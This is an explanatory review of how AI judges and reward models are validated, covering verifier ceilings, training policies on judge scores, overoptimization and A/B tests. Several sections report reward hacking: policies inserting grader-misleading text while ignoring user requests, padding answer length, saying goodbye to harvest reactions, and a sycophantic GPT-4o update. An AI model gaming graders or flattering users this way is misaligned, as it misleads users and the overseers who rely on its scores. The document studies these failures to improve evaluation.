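In the normal model, the gain keeps growing with the number of answers. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) shows why it often stops growing when the judge is a verifier, which accepts or rejects each answer, and it sometimes accepts wrong ones. The proportion of mistakes among the accepted answers stays the same however many answers the policy writes.

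Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for one prompt. Suppose each answer is right with probability $p$, and the verifier accepts right answers at rate $\tau$ and wrong ones at rate $f$. A developer who picks at random among the accepted answers submits a right one with probability

$$\frac{p\tau}{A}\left(1 - (1 - A)^n\right), \qquad A = p\tau + (1-p)f$$

where $A$ is the chance that the verifier accepts any given answer. The term in brackets is the chance that it accepts at least one of the n. This approaches 1, which leaves a ceiling of $p\tau/A$. If 20% of answers are right and the verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, the success rate is 48% with four answers and 69% with sixteen. It stays at 69% with a million. Perfect selection would succeed 97% of the time with sixteen answers, so the verifier's recovery falls as n grows, from 73%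 at four answers to 63% at sixteen. A recovery measured at one n may not hold at another.

Stroebl and colleagues showed the ceiling on programming tasks, using a benchmark's original tests as the verifier and a much larger set of tests as the truth. Some weaker models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited samples. When wrong programs that passed were penalized, the best number of attempts was often below ten. Models solve the easy tasks in the first few attempts, so the programs the verifier accepts later come mostly from hard tasks, where a passing program is more likely to be wrong.

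The strength of the policy matters in two ways. Stroebl and colleagues found that a larger share of passing programs were wrong when they came from weaker models. Iyengar found that the share of wrong programs that pass rises with the model's ability, from 1.5% for the small model Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. Both can be true because a strong model makes fewer mistakes, but its mistakes are harder to catch. For reward models with an adjustable pass mark, the rise disappeared when Iyengar reset the mark for each policy.

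Adding more judges doesn't necessarily raise the maximum success rate, because judges tend to accept the same wrong answers. In data that Iyengar analysed from eight language-model judges, a third of the wrong answers to a set of math problems were each accepted by at least six judges. Using the majority of nine verdicts instead of a single verdict barely changed the success rate on those problems, though it raised the rate by as much as 4.8 points on graduate-level science questions.

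When the developer keeps the top-scoring answer, the highest achievable success rate depends on how many of the highest-scoring answers are right. On the math problems, picking the answer that a combination of verifiers scored highest gave success rates of 86% to 93%, compared with about 81% for accept-or-reject judging. On the science questions, the same method gave about 43%, which was worse than a single verdict from one judge. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* cites a related theoretical result that the average reward from best-of-n may stop rising with n if the policy gives good answers too little probability.

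When n is large, the judge's rare errors also become common among its picks. Suppose one answer in a thousand contains a phrase that earns the top score regardless of the answer's quality. With four answers per prompt, the phrase affects 0.4% of the picks and hardly changes the result, but with a thousand answers it affects 63%.

### How hard best-of-n pushes on a judge

Always keeping the best of n answers in effect creates a new policy. Researchers use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far this policy has moved from the original. It is the logarithm of how many times more likely each answer has become, averaged over the new policy's answers.

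For best-of-n the calculation is short. Let $u$ be the share of the original policy's answers that score below a given answer. If no scores tie, $u$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1 under the original policy, and the best of n answers has density $n u^{n-1}$. The average of $\log u$ for the best answer is $-1/n$, so

$$\text{KL} = \log n + (n-1)\left(-\frac{1}{n}\right) = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

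Ties make the divergence smaller, so in general the formula is an upper bound. With natural logarithms, the formula gives 0.64 for four answers and 1.84 for sixteen. A developer would need about 60,000 answers per prompt to reach a divergence of 10.

Selection is a mild form of pressure because it can make an answer at most n times as likely. With sixteen samples, an answer that the policy gives once in a million attempts will be selected at most once in 62,500. Training can turn the same answer into the policy's usual reply if the judge rewards it enough. A judge can therefore do well at best-of-16 and still have serious faults that only training would expose. Malik and colleagues found that the benchmark scores that closely tracked best-of-16 results predicted the results of PPO training much less well.

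## Policies trained on the judge's scores as the test

If a developer plans to train on a judge's scores, the most direct test is to do the training and see how good the policy becomes. To compare several judges this way, the developer takes four steps:

1. Fix the base model, the prompts, the training algorithm and its settings.
2. Train one copy of the base model on each judge's scores.
3. Measure the trained policies and the untrained base model by a standard that doesn't depend on any of the judges.
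4. Compare the judges by how good their policies are.

Nobody has to label individual verdicts, but every judge needs its own training run.

### Nine judges and 12,190 votes

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) ran this test on nine reward models in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open chat model, generated 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, most of which came from Chatbot Arena users. Every reward model scored the same answers. For each prompt and reward model, the researchers made a training pair. The winner was the answer the reward model scored highest, and the loser was the answer at a randomly drawn place in its ranking, with the same draw used for all nine models. The researchers then used DPO to train a separate copy of Llama on each reward model's pairs.

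For six days in September 2024, Arena visitors compared the nine policies and three unmodified Llama models without knowing which was which. They cast 12,190 votes, so each model took part in about 2,000 comparisons.

The experimenters also wanted to know whether a measure that took less work could have predicted the result. They had 16,038 earlier Arena votes on answers from 20 other models. A judge's accuracy is the share of those votes it agreed with, excluding ties. Its Spearman correlation measures how well its combined verdicts ranked the 20 models.

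| Judge | Accuracy on single votes | Spearman on 20 models | Arena score of its policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene 70B | 66.6% | 0.93 | 1216 |
| Athene 8B | 64.6% | 0.91 | 1209 |
| InternLM2 7B | 62.1% | 0.76 | 1204 |
| OffsetBias 8B | 59.1% | 0.69 | 1200 |
| ArmoRM 8B | 60.6% | 0.89 | 1189 |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 62.4% | 0.88 | 1176 |
| Skywork Gemma 27B | 56.6% | 0.95 | 1173 |
| InternLM2 20B | 61.0% | 0.76 | 1173 |
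| Nemotron 340B | 59.3% | 0.86 | 1172 |

The untrained base model scored 1178, and each score has a margin of error of about 10 points. Five policies therefore scored higher than the base model, some more clearly than others, and four did no better. The best policy led by 38 points, which means voters would prefer it to the base model only about 55% of the time.

The judges' accuracy was the best predictor of the policies' results. Frick and colleagues report a correlation of 0.77, and the overall figures in the table give 0.71. The correlation rose to 0.80 when they rated each judge by its accuracy on the kinds of prompt where it did poorly, perhaps because training can exploit any weak area. The judges' ability to rank models had almost no correlation with the results (−0.05 between the table's Spearman column and the Arena scores). Scores on the original RewardBench, then the standard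 benchmark for reward models, correlated negatively with the results.

These correlations are all imprecise because they are based on only nine judges. The comparison also favored accuracy, since voters on the same website supplied both the accuracy labels and the final scores.

### Good rankings from a poor training signal

Skywork Gemma 27B ranked the 20 models in almost the right order, even though it agreed with voters on only 56.6% of single comparisons. This is possible because each model appeared in about 1,600 comparisons. If the judge's mistakes don't depend on which model wrote the answer, they mostly cancel out, and chance changes a model's win rate by only about one percentage point.

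DPO used the same judge's scores to choose the preferred answer from 16 by one model. A judge can rank models by features that strong models share, such as thoroughness, but these features may hardly vary among one model's answers to one prompt. Those answers' scores may then differ mostly because of noise or an irrelevant preference.

Training also averages over thousands of prompts, so a judge's random mistakes partly cancel and mainly slow the learning, but consistent ones remain. If a judge slightly prefers answers that open with a compliment, that preference may barely affect a ranking of models that all open their answers the same way, but a policy trained on the judge's scores can learn to give more compliments.

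### Similar judges, different policies

Malik and colleagues ran a best-of-16 test on 113 reward models and also trained policies with PPO on 17 of them. The starting model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, averaged 54.1 on nine tasks, while a related model trained with DPO on the same kind of preference data averaged 60.3.

On Malik and colleagues' benchmark, RewardBench 2, the lowest-scoring reward models tended to produce worse policies, but those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies about as good as the DPO model. In this setting, training could identify poor judges but not rank the decent ones. The researchers used each policy's best checkpoint (a copy saved during training) across a variety of settings, which may have hidden some differences. A policy that peaked and then collapsed could look as good as one that kept improving.

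Some reward models with high benchmark scores produced much worse policies, or no improvement. The largest drops in performance came when the reward model and the policy had different lineages. Tulu 3 8B SFT and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct descend from the same Llama base model, yet reward models built from Instruct worked poorly for training Tulu. Performance also fell when the reward model was trained on different prompts from those used in PPO. The lineage problem persisted when the experimenters loosened the penalty that keeps the policy close to its starting point.

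Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, removed differences of lineage by building everything from one 8B Llama model. They trained ten reward models on the same preference data after reversing a different share of the labels for each. Every reward model then took a turn as the true measure of quality while the other nine served as judges, which gave 90 combinations. They scored each judge by

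$$\frac{\text{true gain from training on the judge}}{\text{true gain from training on the true measure}}$$

This score is much like recovery, but it uses a policy trained on the true measure in place of perfect selection. The judges' accuracy had a Spearman correlation with the score of 0.75 for best-of-n policies and 0.61 for policies trained with PPO. Judges with similar accuracy still led to policies of quite different quality.

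Gains on a particular kind of prompt were also harder to predict with PPO than with best-of-n. The judge's accuracy on math prompts correlated at 0.61 with the math gains from best-of-n but at only 0.15 with those from PPO. Wen and colleagues suggest that different kinds of prompt influence one another during PPO. Having the judge rank five answers per prompt instead of two made its test results slightly more predictive, raising the correlation for PPO from 0.64 to about 0.69.

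Later experiments also found that reward models' benchmark scores only weakly predicted how well the policies trained on them performed. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can follow individual users' preferences, had a Spearman correlation of 0.37 with PPO results, compared with 0.03 and 0.14 for the two rival benchmarks it tested. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) trained the same 7B policy with reward models of different sizes. With a 7B reward model, the policy raised its scores by writing longer answers, while answer lengths stayed much more stable with a 72B one. Higher RewardBench scores didn't always lead to better policies, and how easily the policy could exploit the reward model in this way mattered more.

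### Why an accurate judge can be slow to train on

Accuracy depends only on how a judge ranks answers. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) show in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart the scores are. They measure this with reward variance, the variance of the judge's scores across answers the policy is likely to give to one prompt.

The reason lies in how training changes the policy. In a simple model where each answer has its own adjustable parameter, one step of training changes answer $i$'s parameter in proportion to

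$$p_i\,(r_i - \bar{r})$$

where $p_i$ is the answer's current probability, $r_i$ its score and $\bar{r}$ the policy's average score. If all the likely answers score nearly the same, every change is tiny.

Suppose a policy gives answers A, B and C equally often and almost never gives the gibberish answer D.

| Answer | True quality | First judge | Second judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.9 |
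| B | 0.6 | 0.90 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.88 | 0.4 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first judge gets the order right, and the second reverses B and C. But the first judge uses nearly its whole scale to separate gibberish from everything else. Its reward variance for this policy is 0.0003, compared with 0.087 for the second. By the formula, true quality initially rises 12.5 times as fast with the less accurate judge.

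The result reverses for a weaker policy that gives B half the time and D the other half. The first judge's scores for the two answers differ by 0.9 and the second judge's by 0.2, so the policy improves 4.5 times as fast with the first judge. The best judge to train on therefore depends on the policy.

Razin and colleagues prove general versions of both points. The time a policy needs to improve by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the inverse cube root of the reward variance, so cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises the minimum time tenfold. They prove this bound for language models in general, but their results comparing judges assume the simpler model with a parameter for each answer.

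A test of the theory used seven scoring rules to train a 2.8B model, with a separate reward model as the truth. One rule kept the true order but squeezed the scores together, which gave it perfect accuracy and a variance of 0.111. True quality rose more slowly with this rule than with one that had a variance of 0.630 and ordered only 66% of the policy's answer pairs correctly. Across the six rules other than the true scores themselves, the gain in true quality after one pass through the prompts had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. The rule with squeezed scores was included by design, so the negative correlation doesn't mean that accuracy usually does harm.

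The advantage of high variance can also be temporary. With longer training, gains from the imperfect judges levelled off sooner than those from the true scores, and could reverse.

Reward variance can't explain the differences between the nine policies that Arena users voted on. DPO and best-of-n both ignore the size of the gap between two scores, and with best-of-n a perfectly accurate judge is always the best choice.

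### Overoptimization

Training a policy for long enough can make it worse even as the judge's scores keep rising. Overoptimization begins when raising the judge's score further lowers true quality.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how this happens. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold model", as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained judges with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on those labels. Finally, they optimized policies against each judge and tracked the gold model's scores for the policies' answers.

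They measured how far a policy had moved as $d = \sqrt{\text{KL}}$, the square root of its KL divergence from the starting policy. The change in the gold score closely followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

$\alpha$ sets how quickly true quality improves at first, and $\beta$ sets how quickly the gains erode. Their values differ between the two methods, and the formula for reinforcement learning (RL) doesn't hold for policies very close to the starting one. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

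Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the peak is at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, where the gain is $\alpha^2/4\beta$. For reinforcement learning, it is at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, where the gain is $\beta d$.

Under these formulas, which judge looks better can depend on the amount of optimization. In an invented example, one judge has an $\alpha$ of 1.2 and a $\beta$ of 0.4, and another has an $\alpha$ of 1 and a $\beta$ of 0.25. With about six answers per prompt ($d = 1$), the first judge gains 0.80 and the second 0.75. With about 1,400 answers ($d = 2.5$), the first gains 0.50 and the second 0.94. A developer who tested both with six answers would choose the judge that does worse with 1,400.

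Gao and colleagues also varied the conditions:

- **Judge size:** larger judges reached higher gold scores. In reinforcement learning, $\alpha$ was about the same for every size, so the difference lay in $\beta$.
- **Training data:** judges trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance, whatever their size.
- **Policy size:** a larger policy gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.
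- **KL penalty:** penalizing the policy for moving away from its starting point worked like stopping early. It didn't improve the gold score at a given divergence, though the experimenters warn that this may depend on the settings.
- **Method:** reinforcement learning moved the policy much further than best-of-n for the same gain, so divergence isn't a fair way to compare the two.

Random error in the judge can't by itself explain a fall in true quality. If a judge's score is true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, answers with higher scores are still better on average, though by less than the scores suggest. A decline implies that high scores come from something that makes answers worse, or at least that the noise behaves differently among extreme scores.

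Wen and colleagues found that a judge's accuracy poorly predicts how much quality will decline. Quality hardly fell under heavy best-of-n selection when they used one of their reward models as the truth, but it fell clearly with nearly every judge when they used another, even though the judges had similar accuracy.

### Training on judges that reason

The earlier experiments mostly used reward models that return only a number. More recent judges often write an explanation or a longer chain of reasoning before giving a verdict. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two such judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, which had almost the same accuracy on three labeled benchmarks (87.9% and 88.5% on RewardBench 2, for example). A Qwen3-8B policy trained on Qwen3-14B's verdicts kept improving, but one trained on RRM-32B's collapsed, although the scores each judge gave its policy rose steadily.

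Lai and colleagues think the judges' explanations show why. They used Gemini 3 Pro to compare these with reference explanations and found that RRM-32B gave unsound reasons for 59% of its correct verdicts on one benchmark, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B. Across their judges, ordinary accuracy had a correlation of 0.22 to 0.38 with the quality of the trained policies, depending on the benchmark. A stricter score, which counted a correct verdict only if the reasons were sound, had a correlation of 0.92 to 0.96.

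The collapsed policy probably accounts for much of that contrast. Among the six other judges whose policies have published averages, ordinary accuracy correlates with the policies' results at 0.65 to 0.81, and the stricter score at 0.81 to 0.92. Checking the reasons still improves the correlation, but by less than in the headline figures.

Here too, whether the policy improved depends on which outcome is measured. The best policy raised the average over eight benchmarks from 53.9 to 61.7. It gained only on the three conversation benchmarks, which use AI graders, and did slightly worse on the other five, which test math, science, coding and following precise instructions.

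In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) show how badly an AI grader can mislead. They used the open model gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge and trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce its ratings from 0 to 9. They then trained three policies against the Qwen3 judges using GRPO, a relative of PPO that samples a group of answers to each prompt and favors those that score above the group's average. GRPO divides the scores by their standard deviation within the group, which should offset small gaps between scores but also magnifies any noise in them.

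Training one policy for 1,200 steps took about 120 hours. Training with a reasoning judge used 64 GPUs, half of them only to run the judge. The table compares five of the judges. Agreement is on a scale where 1 is perfect.

| Judge | Agreement with the gold judge | Did its policies earn lasting high gold scores? |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 0.88 | No |
| 14B, no reasoning, with a checklist for each prompt | 0.90 | No |
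| 4B, reasoning, trained only on the gold judge's ratings | 0.85 | No |
| 4B, reasoning, also trained on the gold judge's reasoning | 0.86 | Yes |
| 8B, reasoning, also trained on the gold judge's reasoning | 0.89 | Yes |

The two 4B judges differed by less than 0.01 in their agreement on existing answers but had opposite results, so agreement didn't determine the outcome. Larger judges without reasoning delayed the fall in gold scores, but neither size nor a KL penalty prevented it.

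Liu and colleagues read 100 outputs from one of the policies with high gold scores. All 100 failed to do what the user had asked and included text that misled the grader about their quality. The misleading text still worked after they rewrote the gold judge's instructions to target it. A developer who looked only at the gold scores would miss this and conclude that the last two judges were excellent.

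The same strategy also worked on a different grader. On the creative writing part of Arena-Hard, where GPT-4.1 compares pairs of answers, the 8B policy scored 89.6%, ahead of much stronger models such as Gemini 2.5. Scoring the trained policy with an independent AI grader is therefore not enough to validate the judge. People need to read some of the outputs, or the developer needs an outcome that persuasive text can't change, such as whether a program runs.

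The gold score in this experiment never began to decline, so the curves that Gao and colleagues fitted would have given no warning. It rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps, and a shorter test would have missed the much faster rise that followed, apparently as the policies learned what the grader would accept.

### What else shapes a trained policy

If a policy trained on the judge's scores is good when properly measured, the judge's faults weren't serious enough to spoil training with that base model, algorithm and training length. This doesn't show that the judge caused the whole improvement. When Lai and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B using Qwen3-8B itself as the judge, the average score rose by 4.2 points, more than half of the 7.8 points gained with their best judge.

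Comparing a policy only with the untrained base model can therefore make a judge look much better than it is. A fairer comparison includes a policy trained on a judge that takes little compute or is deliberately simple, such as a rule that always prefers the longer answer. Frick and colleagues found that this rule agreed with 59.8% of Arena votes, a higher rate than three of their nine reward models. They didn't train a policy on it, so nobody knows how much of the best policies' lead such a policy would have reproduced.

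A bad policy is harder to interpret than a good one. The judge may be inaccurate, or it may be accurate but give scores too close together for that policy to learn from. Its model lineage may also be a poor match for the policy's, or the training may have gone on too long. A moderate amount of extra work can distinguish several of these causes. Saved checkpoints show whether the policy was better than the base model at any point in training. If the judge does well at best-of-n on the same policy's answers, it probably ranks them correctly, and the training is more likely at fault. A second run with a different base model tests for a lineage mismatch.

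If only the judge differs between training runs, a developer can attribute differences between the policies to the judges, apart from luck in individual runs. Frick and colleagues trained one policy per judge, so their margins of error account for chance variation in the vote but not in training. The ranking of the judges may also change in another setting. Razin and colleagues trained several base models against four public reward models, and the reward model that produced the largest true gain varied with the base model. A company that switches to a new base model should therefore repeat the test, even if it keeps the same judge.

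## User behaviour in deployment as the test

A policy can do well on benchmarks and still disappoint the people who use it. Companies with large products usually check for this by running an A/B test, an experiment that randomly assigns users to the current version or a changed one. Because the assignment is random, the company can attribute a difference in task completion or retention to the change if the difference is larger than chance would explain.

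The same experiment tests any judge that scored both versions' answers to the same requests beforehand. The company compares the difference between the judge's average scores with the difference in users' behaviour during the A/B test. One such comparison is weak evidence, since a judge that guessed would pick the better version half the time. With a few dozen comparisons, the company can check whether larger gains in the judge's score went with larger gains for users.

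In *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, Schultzberg (2026) argues that launch decisions need this kind of record. A judge can agree with people about single answers, or rank very different models correctly, and yet not help predict whether the next change to the instructions will benefit users.

The measured differences in judge score and user behaviour are both noisy, because the judge scores a limited sample of answers and the A/B test has a limited number of users. In Schultzberg's example, the true effects of changes on the judge's score and on users have a squared correlation of 0.6. The measured effects have reliabilities of 0.8 for the judge and 0.5 for users, so the company would observe a squared correlation of only 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24. It can correct for the noise using the standard errors from its tests.

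The past changes also need to resemble the next one. Schultzberg constructed an example with two kinds of change, and within each kind the judge's score had no relation to the outcome. Pooling the two kinds gave a squared correlation of 0.81.

### Shipping bad changes and rejecting good ones

A company that acts on the judge's scores without running an A/B test can ship a change that doesn't help users, or reject one that would have helped.

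Schultzberg's example is an AI support agent. The judge checks whether replies resolve customers' tickets correctly, and the outcome is whether a ticket stays resolved for seven days without a human stepping in. On average, a change raises the judge's pass rate by 0.5 percentage points (standard deviation 2) and the true resolution rate by 0.05 points (standard deviation 0.3). The measured difference in the judge's pass rate has a standard error of 1 point. If these quantities are normally distributed, 1,000 changes would turn out as follows under two rules.

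| | Ship if the judge's score rises, otherwise reject | Ship above +2.94 points, reject below −3.02, test the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Shipped | 588 | 138 |
| Shipped, but no help to users | 137 (23% of those shipped) | 7 (5%) |
| Rejected | 412 | 58 |
| Rejected, but would have helped | 115 (28% of those rejected) | 3 (5%) |
| Sent to an A/B test | 0 | 804 |

The second rule allows a decision without an A/B test only when the chance of a mistake is at most 10%. The judge in this example is fairly good, with a true correlation of 0.77, but four in five changes still need a test.

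A company would have to estimate these thresholds from its past tests. Schultzberg simulated rules meant to keep bad changes below 5% of all changes shipped. Of the rules estimated from 100 past tests, 20% missed that target, compared with 6% of those estimated from 400.

A judge that treats the two versions differently can reverse the result. In Schultzberg's example, the judge is 3 percentage points less likely to recognise a correct reply when the new version wrote it, which makes a true gain of 2 points appear as a loss of 0.25. Scoring more replies makes this estimate more precise but does not correct the error.

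A company that ships without tests also stops learning whether the judge still predicts the outcome. Schultzberg proposes running A/B tests on a random share of the changes that the rule would have shipped anyway. In a public archive of headline tests, the relationship was so weak that the same method would have shipped nothing.

### Judges as a filter before experiments

A judge can be useful even if nobody trusts it to replace an A/B test, because most changes don't work. Spotify's *Better Experiments with LLM Evals* (May 2026) reported that only about 12% of the company's A/B tests end with a shipped improvement. It recommends using judges to discard weak candidates, then testing the rest in experiments.

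Even a mediocre judge can usefully screen ideas before they are tested. Suppose 12% of a company's ideas are worth shipping, and the judge passes 80% of those and 40% of the rest. If the company tests only the ideas that pass, the share of worthwhile ideas among those tested rises from 12% to 21%. The company runs fewer than half as many tests, but it also loses one worthwhile idea in five.

Spotify's teams also roll back about 42% of launched experiments to prevent harm to secondary measures, such as crash rates, session length and retention. According to Spotify, no offline evaluation had detected those problems. A judge that reads a model's answers cannot detect an increase in app crashes.

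Spotify advises teams to run their judges on data from finished A/B tests and check whether users did better with the version the judge preferred. This check is harder if only changes with high scores reach the experiment, because the company never learns how the discarded ones would have done, and the narrower range of scores lowers the correlation between scores and user outcomes.

Other companies report closer agreement between their judges and users. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) reports a strong correlation between offline scores and live results for support agents at the bank Nubank. In A/B tests of the bank's card-delivery agent, a customer satisfaction score rose by 37 points over earlier versions, and the share of customers who got help without a human rose by 29 points. These gains are weaker evidence about the judge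 than the correlation is, because the team had also redesigned the agents' instructions and tools.

*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a five-week A/B test on tens of millions of members of a streaming service. Some saw explanations of why the service had recommended a title, and others saw none. The system that produced the explanations had met the judge's standard. Sessions in which people found something to watch rose by 0.3%. But no group saw explanations that the judge had rated poorly, so the test can't show whether the judge's standard made any difference.

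### Two judges that picked a winner

Amazon has published two cases in which the version an AI judge preferred later won a live test. In the first, *SAER* (Liu, Regulagedda and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of recommending beauty products. One suggested items that other customers had bought together, and the other suggested items with similar descriptions. Claude 4.5 Sonnet compared the two lists for each of 200 customers. It preferred the bought-together list for 51.5% of them and the similar-description list for 33.0%, and the rest were ties. The comparisons took about 30 minutes and cost $28.

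A four-week A/B test then showed the recommendations more than 10 million times. The first method, which the judge had preferred, had a click-through rate of 0.619%, compared with 0.523% for the second. That many impressions leave little doubt about which method won, but the test confirmed only one of the judge's predictions. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a single experiment can't establish a general relationship, and that the judge and the customers may have preferred the same method for different reasons.

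The second case comes from an Amazon shopping app in India, where many customers typed queries that mixed Hindi and English. The developers considered two ways of rewriting the queries. One translated them and corrected mistakes, and the other also preserved terms such as "kurti" that appear in Indian product listings. In *PRECISE*, Divekar and Majumder (2026) estimated how relevant the top search results would be, using 100 queries with human labels and 8,400 that only Claude 3 Sonnet had judged.

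Their method is a form of prediction-powered inference, which uses a small labeled sample to correct a judge's bias. In its simplest form,

$$\text{estimate} = \text{judge's average on the 8,400} + \text{average of (human} - \text{judge) on the 100}$$

If the judge is too generous by the same amount in both samples, the second term removes the excess. The table shows the estimated share of the top four results that met a strict standard of relevance. Amazon disguised the baseline, so only the differences between versions are meaningful.

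| | Original queries | Translated | Translated, keeping Indian terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 human labels alone | 61.1% | 65.7% | 63.6% |
| Judge alone | 82.0% | 84.0% | 84.3% |
| Both combined | 55.3% | 60.3% | 59.4% |
| Change in daily sales in the A/B test | – | +4.07% | +1.74% |

The combined estimate put the three versions in the order that the A/B test later confirmed. However, the 100 human labels alone gave the same order, and the judge's scores alone put the wrong version narrowly ahead. Divekar and Majumder also calculated relevance in five other ways, by changing the standard or counting fewer results. Plain translation came first in all six calculations with the human labels alone, but in only three with the combined method. The live test therefore supports the human labels more than it supports the judge.

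Adding the judge's scores can still make an estimate more precise. In *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (Divekar, 2026), adding them to 30 labeled queries from a public shopping dataset reduced the estimate's standard error from 4.45 to 3.50 points.

### Predicting the winners of 330 tests

A much larger set of A/B tests gives a less favourable result. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, Dooskin (2026) asked Gemini 3 Flash to predict which of two versions of a web page had won a real A/B test, given screenshots of both. Dooskin's company, Squoosh, is developing a product that makes such predictions. Dooskin preregistered the main experiments, committing to hypotheses and pass marks before collecting the predictions.

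The 330 tests came from a marketing agency's case library, in which the changed page had won about 76% of the time. Teams build pages they expect to win, and agencies tend to publish their successes. On catalogues like this one, a judge can score about 75% to 85% just by always preferring the changed page.

Dooskin therefore used Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, given how often each answer occurs. The judge's kappa was 0.14, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.25. But nearly half of the library's winners came from tests without statistically significant results. On the 150 tests with significant results, kappa was 0.11 and the interval included zero. A larger Gemini model did no better.

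The judge voted 16 to 20 times on each test. When Dooskin counted only the tests with a lead of at least 60% of the votes, about half the total, kappa on the significant results rose to 0.31. Dooskin examined four cut-offs, so the rise may be partly due to luck.

A preregistered trial then used 109 tests that had played no part in choosing the cut-offs, and counted only the 33 unanimous votes. The judge was right on 76% of them, but always choosing the changed page would have been right on 94%. The judge picked the original page six times and was wrong each time, and it missed both tests that the original had won. Kappa was −0.10. The plan required about 140 unanimous votes for a firm conclusion, so Dooskin calls the trial inconclusive.

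An earlier run had included 31 of those 33 tests, and the judge gave the same unanimous answer on each of them in both runs. Its predictions were perfectly repeatable but useless, at least in this small sample.

Fifteen practitioners with at least two years' experience of A/B testing found the task just as hard. They predicted the winners of 50 tests no better than chance, with a kappa of −0.03. They agreed with one another much more than with the actual results, with a kappa of 0.53. Screenshots may contain too little information about how customers will behave. A judge that reads a chatbot's replies has more of what the user sees, so it could do better than these results suggest.

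### When few users leave a rating

Users of one Amazon chatbot rated fewer than 5% of its responses. In *From Metrics to Meaning*, Zhao, Patterson and colleagues tried to make up for the missing ratings with a judge that scores every response on six qualities, such as whether it sticks to its sources. They fitted a model that predicts users' ratings from those scores, then used it to estimate how an update had affected satisfaction among all users.

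For one group of questions, the actual ratings fell by 0.36 after the update, while the model estimated a fall of 0.03. Over all questions, the actual ratings rose by 0.16, but the model estimated a fall of 0.06.

Zhao and colleagues think the model's estimate is closer to the truth, because people with strong reactions are more likely to leave ratings. That could explain the difference, but the model learned from the same voluntary ratings and may have inherited their bias. Its estimates would also be small if the judge's scores predicted ratings only weakly. The comparison was between February and March rather than between random groups of users, so other changes between the months could have affected either estimate.

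Users may also ask different questions because the model has changed. If a new coding assistant is better, people may bring it harder problems, so its completion rate may not rise. An offline comparison on fixed requests would miss this. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) gives a condition under which the offline and live rankings are sure to agree. To apply the condition, a company has to estimate from past launches how much a new model changes what people ask.

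### Training a chatbot to earn hearts

Meta has tested a judge against live user behaviour, both before and after training on the judge's scores. Users of its chatbot can attach a heart, called a Love reaction, to a reply, and do so for about 0.1% of replies. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which replies would get one.

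Han and colleagues first checked the reward model against past A/B tests of ten chatbot versions, none of which Meta had trained directly to earn Love reactions. The average predicted score on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts correlated at 0.95 with the changes in Love reactions measured in those tests. They concluded that Meta could use the score, along with other checks, to decide which models to release.

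They then trained three policies that differed only in the weight given to this score, and ran each in a live test on at least a million prompts.

| Weight on predicted Love | Live Love reactions | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often leave a heart at the end of a conversation, and replies containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as average to receive one. Both policies trained on the score learned to say goodbye, and they asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. The one with the higher weight sometimes said goodbye in every reply, even though the user was continuing the conversation.

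More training on the reward model's score did produce more hearts, so the model kept predicting the outcome correctly, unlike in the overoptimization that Gao and colleagues measured. The problem was the outcome itself, because goodbyes and a cheerful tone could raise the number of hearts. A judge can have very high predictive validity for an outcome that isn't worth maximising.

Han and colleagues chose Love reactions partly because they correlate with retention. New users whose share of Love reactions was 10 percentage points higher on their first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. But the most heavily trained policy raised the rate of Love reactions only from 0.1% to 0.128% of replies. Even if Love reactions caused people to stay, which the correlation doesn't establish, this increase would raise the odds of retention by only about 0.02%.

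### An update that passed its A/B tests

OpenAI had a more public failure with a flattering update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, which it withdrew in April 2025. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that offline evaluations generally looked good and that the small number of users in the A/B tests seemed to like the new version. OpenAI had not included a test for sycophancy, the tendency to please users by flattering them or endorsing their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI decided that the users' response outweighed the testers' impressions and launched the update.

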